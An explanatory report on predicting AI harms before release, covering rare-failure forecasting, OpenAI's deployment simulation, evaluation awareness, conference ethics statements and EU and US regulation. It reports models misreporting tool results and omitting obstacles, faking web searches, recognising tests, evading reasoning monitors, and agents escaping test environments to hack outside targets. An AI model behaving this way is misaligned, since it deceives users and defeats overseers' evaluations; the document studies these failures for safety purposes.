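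Experience alone would not be enough either. A counsellor knows that a distressed teenager may keep talking for hours, and an engineer may know that a chatbot's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. Someone has to connect those two facts before the launch, which is a good reason to have the counsellor and the engineer discuss the product together.

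## Forecasts made from measurements before release

A team that has listed the right harms must still use tests to estimate how often each one will happen after release. Safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the largest models answer billions of queries a day. A failure can therefore be too rare to appear in a test and still hurt people every week.

The chance of at least one failure in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. Suppose a chatbot fails badly once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations, which is very large by the industry's standards, has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure. If people then hold 100 million conversations with the chatbot after release, about ten will go wrong. About nine in ten companies in this position would see no failures in testing, and almost all of those would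 have several after release.

The perfect result shows that the failure rate is probably below about 3 in a million, but a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 300 failures in 100 million conversations.

Bigger tests soon become too expensive. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to get more information from each test question, and researchers at OpenAI have tried to make tests resemble real use.

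### Extrapolating from the riskiest questions

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that gets a safe answer today may get an unsafe one on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a particular query produces a particular behaviour its "elicitation probability". A query that gets an unsafe answer 1 time in 1,000 and one that gets an unsafe answer 1 time in a billion will both usually pass a single test, but a developer should worry far more about the first.

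As a harmless example, suppose the makers of the study-help chatbot want it to give hints for algebra problems but never the finished answer. They collect 1,000 questions from pupils and estimate how often the chatbot gives away the answer to each. It does so 1 time in 1,000 for the riskiest question and 1 time in 10,000 for the tenth-riskiest. The makers want to predict how often it will give away the answer to the riskiest question once pupils have asked 100,000 questions.

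Jones and colleagues found that this worsens in a fairly regular way. Write the risk of the riskiest question as 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on, and count the zeros. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the number of zeros shrinks by the same proportion. In symbols, if *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, then

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

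The developer estimates the constants *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest test queries. The relationship is a straight line on logarithmic scales, and the developer makes the forecast by extending that line to a larger *n*.

Among the 1,000 algebra questions, one in 100 is at least as risky as the tenth-riskiest, which has four zeros (a 1 in 10,000 chance), and the riskiest has three (1 in 1,000). A tenfold increase in *n* therefore multiplies the number of zeros by three quarters. That gives 2.25 zeros for 10,000 questions, or about 1 in 180, and 1.69 zeros for 100,000 questions, or about 1 in 49. If pupils ask 100,000 questions, the makers should expect at least one question to get the answer about 2% of the time, even though no question in the test did so more than 0.1% of the time.

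The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels. The theory also allows other patterns, and Jones and colleagues have only a suggestive argument for expecting this one, so the main evidence for it is that it fits the data.

The same estimates give the chance that at least one of *n* different queries, each asked once, goes wrong:

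1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The chance that at least one query goes wrong can be high even if no single query looks dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of going wrong, it is about 86%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries designed to draw harmful information out of a model. The queries covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 for each. They made forecasts from a small part of each set and checked them against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, including tests with only 100 queries, 72% were.

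If a forecast of 1 in 1,000 is accurate to within a factor of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. A company could learn from such a forecast that something will probably happen, but not whether to expect thirty cases a week or sixty. Some forecasts were off by much more. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, although most of the probabilities were so small that even a large factor made little absolute difference.

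A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test scores, instead of focusing on the riskiest, was off by a factor of more than 200. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the riskiest queries. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it for a company deciding whether to launch.

Most of these forecasts were about the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating thousands of answers. But a model can reveal the same information in many different words. In a smaller trial that counted any answer containing a key term, the method was right in 75% of cases about whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

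Jones and colleagues also made forecasts for ordinary use. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various jobs and personalities, then forecast how the assistants would answer multiple-choice questions on topics such as seeking power. Their worst-case forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in a real conversation.

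All of these results assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, with the same mix of questions from the same sort of people. If the makers of the study-help chatbot collect their 1,000 questions in a classroom after lunch, the line they draw describes what would happen with 100,000 more after-lunch questions, but not with questions a student types at one in the morning. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and warn that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for a model. They also checked only deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, so extending the line to billions of queries is still a guess, though a sensible one.

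Within those limits, the method is a partial answer to the claim that new abilities appear unpredictably. A failure that seems unexpected may have had a small probability that a developer could have measured beforehand.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids much of the trouble with unrealistic test questions by taking them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in full. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, whose earlier research showed models learning to manipulate users for a thumbs-up, both worked on it. The procedure has five steps:

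1. **Sample:** pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. **Replay:** give the unfinished conversation to the new model and record its next reply.
3. **Audit:** have an automated system search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Count:** fix the instructions for a grader, a language model that decides whether a reply counts as a particular misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
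5. **Check:** after release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model, and compare.

Suppose the study-help chatbot has been running for a year and its makers want to upgrade the model. A random sample of its past conversations may well include one with a distressed pupil late at night, even if no engineer had thought of that case. The new model writes a reply in place of the old one's, and the pupil never sees it. If he had been typing for two hours, the new model has to handle that whole conversation, which a test of single prompts would miss.

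Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment, help with self-harm, or encouragement of unhealthy emotional dependence. The other nine mostly involved honesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished work.

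For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers reconstructed the forecasts afterwards. The test on GPT-5.4 was stricter, because they registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. None of them looked at the outcomes until the following day, so hindsight bias couldn't have influenced the revised forecasts, but OpenAI didn't have these forecasts when it decided to launch.

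### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest thing to forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's usual tests can also forecast this, using "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine kinds of harmful content over three changes of model, for a total of 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the usual tests in 7 (54%). Over all 27, the simulation was right 20 times and the usual tests 16.

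Three of the usual tests' six misses in the smaller group involved extremist content. Every model passed every extremism prompt, so the tests predicted no change each time, but the measured rate in real conversations rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6. These misses are a fair criticism of the usual tests, because a test that every model passes can't detect a change. Without extremism, however, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the usual tests score 7 out of 10, a much smaller gap.

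Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, including some of the best and the worst, looked like this:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Measured for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting facts as true despite its own reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
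| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the top row, false reports about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A company that saw that forecast before release would have had good reason to delay and investigate.

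Over all 20 behaviours, though, the simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It was closer for 11 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Assuming no change is fairly accurate when most rates change little. The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

That last figure makes the simulation look slightly better than it is, because it covers only behaviours already known to have changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The no-change forecast must be wrong by at least that much for these behaviours, and nobody knows in advance which behaviours will change that much. The simulation looks more useful for warning of large changes than for measuring every rate precisely.

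Williams and colleagues also converted the results of the usual tests into estimated rates. The simulation beat these estimates for six of nine behaviours, by a margin that chance alone would produce about 5% of the time. They report that they reached this result after finding and correcting two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. They also report that the forecasts from 6 March, the only GPT-5.4 forecasts made before the launch, had no statistically clear advantage over either the usual tests or the assumption of no change.

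The worst forecast was for the browser trick in the bottom row, which the team calls "calculator hacking". The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates. Large errors remained, so the main problem was the simulated environment and not a change in what users were asking. The replay had generated replies with different software from the live service. The team estimates that with a perfect copy of the live service, its largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team says it has since fixed the software, and forecasts for later models can show whether that was enough.

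The forecast error for emotional reliance matters more here because that behaviour is close to the study-help chatbot's main hazard. The simulation forecast a slight fall from the previous model's rate, but the real rate was about two and a half times as high as the previous model's. In 10 million replies, the forecast rate would produce about 1,060 cases and the real rate about 3,210. The no-change forecast was also closer than the simulation for delusional beliefs and self-harm, but luck may explain those two results because behaviours this rare produce few cases in a sample.

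Forecasting is also difficult because a model doesn't have a single fixed rate for each behaviour. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt, and some presumably came from users. The study-help chatbot's rates will probably vary too, so a forecast based on conversations from August, when few pupils are working, could be badly wrong by exam season. Williams and colleagues used conversations from long periods and now suspect that using only the most recent ones would have been better.

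The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has a short record. The team ran it on a simulation of the GPT-5.1 release and found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. This is encouraging, but it is one fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4. The team calculates that, with 700,000 conversations, it should have caught any new behaviour that occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies, because such a behaviour would have appeared about 20 times. This assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times.

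### Models that recognise a test

If a language model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better than usual, as a learner driver does with an examiner in the car. Its test results are then a weaker guide to how it will behave after release.

Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was a test or a real conversation. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests, depending on the type of test, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of the misclassified real conversations were requests for help with school assignments, so a study-help chatbot may sometimes mistake a real pupil's request for a test.

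These percentages measure whether a model can spot a test when someone asks it to. They don't show that the model was thinking about this during the test or behaved differently as a result. It was much less common for GPT-5.2 to mention in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests of misaligned behaviour, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Replayed conversations were much more like real ones, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on each of the team's three measures.

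Replay becomes harder when the model works as an agent. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in a single task, and a company can't run an unreleased model on live systems to see whether it damages them. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses, using the original record and a copy of the code. Williams and colleagues tested how realistic the simulated runs were by asking a language model judge to pick the real run from a pair. The judge wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

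Newer models have made this realism harder to maintain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. GPT-6 Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But its reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time.

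OpenAI then left out every task in which either model showed signs of awareness, and GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. So awareness that the model put into words doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might. The same report says that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour. Transformer, a publication about AI, pointed out that the true rate of awareness may be higher than the stated one.

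Apollo Research, an independent testing group, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. The model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.

Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise. In its reasoning, it frequently considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute couldn't say how much this affected its actions. A model that believes nobody can get hurt may do things it wouldn't do to a real target, but it may also mistake a real target for a fake one and cause real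 harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary on the card, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

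Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that "similar scores indicate we are losing ground". The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a good score is now weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use than the same score was a year ago. The tests still caught the omitted obstacles, even though the model recognises many tests. A bad result usually deserves more trust than a good one, because a model that recognises a test is unlikely to appear dishonest on purpose. OpenAI relied on bad results when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

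### Forecasts that depend on earlier users

Deployment simulation can forecast a new model's behaviour only by replaying conversations that people have already had with an earlier model, so this kind of foresight depends on hindsight. OpenAI already has such conversations, but a start-up about to launch its first study-help chatbot has none.

A company without conversation data of its own could use public data. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they typed. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave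 more. Public data is more useful to an outside auditor comparing two companies' models than to the makers of a product for teenagers, who need to know how teenagers talk to it.

Because the method depends on earlier users, each release supplies the data to forecast the next. This strengthens the case for iterative deployment, but only when the changes between releases are small. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do. For example, if pupils become able to speak to the study-help chatbot, a year of typed conversations won't show what they will say out loud.

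Replay also generates only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were about how often the model would give bad replies. A more flattering model may also change what users write next, how long they stay, and whether they come back, and their conversations with the previous model can't show those changes.

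The sample excludes "temporary" chats and all chats from people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. People may well choose temporary chats for the subjects that embarrass them most. If so, the sample contains too few of the conversations where a bad reply would matter.

The count also covers only the behaviours that someone has chosen to measure. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI had plenty of conversations to replay but no test for sycophancy. In 2026, the 20 behaviours still don't include sycophancy itself, although they include two of its worst effects, emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions. The audit may find some of the missing behaviours, but teams still need the lists of harms they draw up in workshops.

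A good list can also greatly reduce the number of conversations needed to measure a rare harm. Suppose the study-help chatbot encourages a dangerous idea in 3 out of 100,000 conversations, and that this only happens with distressed pupils, who account for 1% of conversations. The rate among their conversations is then 3 in 1,000. Replaying 1,000 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, while conversations chosen at random would give the same chance only after about 100,000. The makers can then divide the rate for distressed pupils by 100 to get the rate for all pupils.

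Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of deliberately skewed sampling for failures as rare as one in 10 million, which a replay of 1 million ordinary conversations would probably miss. It works if someone, perhaps a school counsellor, has correctly guessed where the failures occur. If some occur in other conversations, such as cheerful ones about quadratics, the estimate will be too low.

Agreement between the forecast and the outcome can be misleading too, because the same grader produces both numbers. If the grader misses half of all dangerous replies, the makers might forecast 15 a week, measure 15 a week after launch, and conclude that the forecast was accurate, while 30 pupils a week receive a dangerous reply. Only people who read a sample of the replies independently would find the mistake.

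A dangerous reply may not injure anyone. Thirty bad replies to thirty pupils also give the same count as thirty to one pupil, who is probably at much greater risk. Some harms involve no bad reply, since a chatbot can be polite and correct every evening while a pupil gradually stops trying to solve problems or stops phoning friends.

To estimate injuries, a company has to multiply the number of bad replies by the chance that each one leads to harm. At thirty a week, the study-help chatbot would produce about 1,560 bad replies a year. If one in 100 leads to serious harm, about 16 pupils would be injured each year; if one in 10,000 does, about one pupil would be injured every six years. The company can't tell which rate is closer by replaying conversations, and compared with that hundredfold range, miscounting the replies by a factor of 1.5 or even 3 is a small error. It would have to learn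 the rate from clinicians, from research on similar pupils, or from following its own users, which is possible only after launch.

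## Rules that require prediction before release

Companies usually hold premortems and forecast failure rates by choice. Since 2020, some conferences and governments have required people to predict harm before they publish research or release a product. The results show what people write when they have to predict harm, and how often doing so changes anything.

### Statements in research papers

In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS made the first large attempt at such a rule, requiring every paper to include a statement of the work's "broader impact" on society, both good and bad. The researchers made the predictions themselves, and reviewers could refer a worrying paper to ethics experts. But the organisers said that they wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, and that researchers doing very theoretical work could write that the requirement didn't apply to them.

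*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, and the shortest statements read only "Not applicable". Authors opted out in this or a similar way in about 10% of papers, including a quarter of those on theory but only 2% of those on applications. Those who did write a statement had little reason to write it well. In a small survey the paper cites, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half less than one.

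The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. One author, Gretchen Krueger, tested the model's answers about suicide in the same year, but the statement's main subjects did not include the danger to a lonely person who confides in the model.

Most broader impact statements named a kind of harm and went little further. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of them for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. About 64% mentioned who might be affected, though often only by naming a field such as healthcare. Only 10% mentioned when the effects might occur, rarely in more detail than "immediate" or "long-term". Efficiency, usually a technical virtue, was the most common theme, ahead of bias and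 privacy. One team wrote that people might use any method of its type for military purposes and that "Our work is no exception", which gives a reader nothing to act on.

Others did much better. The designers of software that plans community health workers' work reached level two by warning that a worker's data-entry mistake could lead to a wrong recommendation and that automated calls might replace some of the workers. But Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors had probably written their statements near the end of the research, when there was little left to change.

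The organisers replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility in discussing their work's effects on society. The checklist prompted them to consider possible negative effects, but any discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers raised that limit from eight pages to nine, but authors could use the extra page for anything, so discussing harm took up space they could have used for results.

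Later versions of the checklist kept the question about whether a paper discusses harm. By 2024, authors who answered "no" were supposed to explain why, according to the checklist text in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). Under the latest instructions, reproduced in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), organisers reject any paper submitted without the checklist, but generally don't reject one because its authors answered "no". *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises such checklists for teaching researchers to treat ethics as bureaucracy.

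The results were no better in language technology, the field closest to chatbots. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,580 ethics statements from papers published in 2022 and 2023. More than a third identified no ethical issue. Of the 2023 statements, 67% contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the researchers had followed a professional code or paid their helpers fairly, while 40% listed concerns.

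Karamolegkou and colleagues also asked 200 people what worried them about the technology. Ordinary users raised isolation, over-dependence and the loss of critical thinking, which are the main hazards of the study-help chatbot. None of these had appeared in the researchers' statements. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers were writing about their own papers while the public was responding to the whole technology. A researcher who finds a better way to parse sentences has no particular reason to discuss loneliness. But if every author considers only one paper, a harm that arises from the finished product may not appear in any statement.

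Whether researchers change their work reveals more than a statement, which takes little effort to write. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied ICLR, another large conference, where reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. They found 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and later appeared in a new version. In 217 of them, the researchers had changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76 (17%) had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing personal identifiers, obtaining consent or adding safety tests. Some researchers made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected.

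The 17% probably understates the effect of the flags. It leaves out abandoned projects and about 640 flagged papers that weren't rejected or withdrawn, though their authors may have made changes to win acceptance. But some of the 76 may have changed for unrelated reasons. In most cases, the flag came after the authors had collected their data and run their experiments. Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend an earlier ethics review and a rule that authors must disclose previous flags when they resubmit a paper.

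### Laws that require companies to look ahead

A government can impose heavier penalties than a conference, but a company only has to look for the harms the law covers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which it defines partly by their actual or "reasonably foreseeable" effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developers make the assessment themselves, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026.

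The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as marking pupils' work, also require a company to consider foreseeable misuse, meaning uses it didn't intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour. That definition would suit the study-help chatbot well, because it is ordinary for a lonely pupil to confide in a sympathetic listener. But a chatbot that only explains algebra and essay plans is probably not on the list of high-risk uses, and lawmakers have postponed those rules until December 2027. The developer of the underlying model would have to assess systemic risks, but may not know the chatbot exists.

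*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies because their AI agents broke out of test environments this summer and hacked other organisations. It also reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, since it exempts research and the harm came before any release.

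The EU's Digital Services Act contains a more specific duty. It applies only to online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a start-up with a million pupils is exempt. The services' owners must assess risks every year, and also before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Outside auditors check compliance each year, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission has added ChatGPT to the list of services covered, which had reached 28. OpenAI will therefore have to assess some changes to ChatGPT before it makes them.

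American states have focused on catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage severe risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Dangerous replies to thirty pupils a week would not qualify, however long they continued, because each injury would be a separate incident.

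Other duties begin only after something has gone wrong. Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Fast reports could still help a regulator warn other companies before they make the same mistake. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework will find few violations if the framework contains few commitments.

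Lawmakers can also predict harms themselves. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. A company can comply without any foresight, because the legislature has already identified the harm and chosen a remedy. This works well for harms that are already widely known, but it doesn't address new ones.

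### Promises that companies write for themselves

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary. A framework typically names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company intends to have ready if a model acquires that ability. The strictest frameworks commit the company in advance to acting on test results.

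Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to stop training more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards ready. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026. It instead promised regular reports on risk and a public list of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments.

The company gave several reasons. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. And no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting a model from theft by a foreign government.

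The first reason is the problem faced by the invented firm, which loses customers to a competitor while it waits, and it fits with Amodei's later call for rules that bind everyone. The second is more awkward for supporters of foresight, because a promise to act on a measurement does little good if the measurement is unclear. But Anthropic could have treated unclear results as dangerous, as it and other companies had done with biological weapons in 2025. It chose to keep more freedom to proceed. Outsiders may learn more about the risks from regular reports than they did under the old policy, but the reports don't oblige anyone to stop.

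OpenAI had already loosened its own framework in 2025 with the clause about competitors' lapses. It tightened its controls in 2026, but in response to the Hugging Face breach, whereas the promise Anthropic removed had been made in advance.

California's law may encourage vague promises. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a firm commitment now carries a legal risk that a statement of goals does not. Legislators could avoid this by setting some minimum commitments.

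### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, has been the most serious test of the duty to assess a new feature before release. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok alter it with a short written request. Many used it to undress people, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

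The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January 2026. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its service in the EU. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* adds that the Commission would check whether X had written a risk report on those features and submitted it before deployment. Opening a case does not prejudge its outcome, and the Commission had not announced a decision by early December. The €120 million fine that X received in late 2025 belongs to a separate case. The EU accepted X's proposed remedies in that case in July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

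Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item", and it did not connect this harm to Grok, which later produced such material. This doesn't prove that X broke the rule about new features, because it could have written a separate report before the launch.

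X might also argue that Grok is a different service with its own risks. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included Grok in its risk assessment. If the Commission disagrees, companies will be able to shorten their assessments by moving a dangerous feature into another product.

The harm itself seems to have been foreseeable. In 2020, a team that had built a tool to make image creation easier warned in its NeurIPS statement that people might use such tools to make harmful deepfakes. The number of abusive images would have been harder to estimate in advance, but X didn't need an estimate to test Grok. A tester could have asked it to undress a person in a photograph and seen the result within a minute.

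More than ten months passed without a decision on the missing report, although it seems simple to check whether a document dated before the launch exists. The Commission also has to judge the quality of X's precautions and give the company a chance to defend itself. A slow decision can still deter other companies, but it does little for people whose pictures have already spread.

The EU has banned AI "nudification" tools, and the ban took effect in the same week of December. Vergnolle doubts that a new law is better than vigorous enforcement of the old one. For this harm, though, a ban has an advantage, because a regulator only has to show what the tool does, without proving what its maker should have expected.

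### Paperwork and changed products

Critics of these duties say that companies respond by writing documents without changing their products. Plenty of evidence supports this. Most of the risk sections in Hugging Face's model cards were blank templates, and most of the resubmitted ICLR papers kept the methods that reviewers had questioned. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the latest reports from large online services as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Its publisher built an AI research tool to help people search the reports.

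A recent case against Meta illustrates the complaint. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) set out its case on scam advertisements, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures to promote false investments. Meta's first four annual reports on Facebook and Instagram had all identified this risk, which remained largely unchanged. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the scams were, and had not taken effective measures against them. Meta can still contest this. If the Commission is right, Meta satisfied level one by naming the harm in four reports, but did not effectively protect users from it.

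But the four reports were useful to the regulator, because without them Meta could have said that the scams had taken it by surprise. A company that has to write down its risks can less easily claim ignorance later, though it may respond as X did and rate a serious risk as low.

Regulators can also fault a company for what it left out. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the "rabbit hole effect" of its main feed. The feed can show a user one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image. Someone who checked each video separately could miss the harm, and the same is true of the messages in a long chatbot conversation.

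The duty to assess a feature before release has changed a product in at least one clear case. In spring 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before the launch, and it threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The rewards closely resembled the daily reward that the study-help team dropped in an afternoon.

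For users, this was hindsight, because the app had already reached them. But the case suggests that such a duty is more likely to work when, as Collingridge would have expected, a feature is new and easy to remove. TikTok had introduced this one in only two countries and could withdraw it without damaging its main business. Scam advertisements on Facebook, by contrast, are a much older problem and part of a service that Meta can't simply switch off.

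One success is a small result for years of reports, though there are probably others. If a manager quietly drops a feature after a lawyer reads a draft assessment, no regulator opens a case and no journalist hears about it, so nobody can count these decisions from published reports. A regulator could learn more by requiring companies to list the features they changed or abandoned after an assessment, with the dates.

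Requiring predictions that can turn out to be wrong would also help. X could describe abuse images as a "low risk item" because the phrase commits the company to nothing specific. A regulator could check a forecast that Grok would produce fewer than five such images per million requests. Before launch, it could ask how X had arrived at the figure, perhaps by a method like OpenAI's deployment simulation, and a month after launch it could ask for the actual rate.
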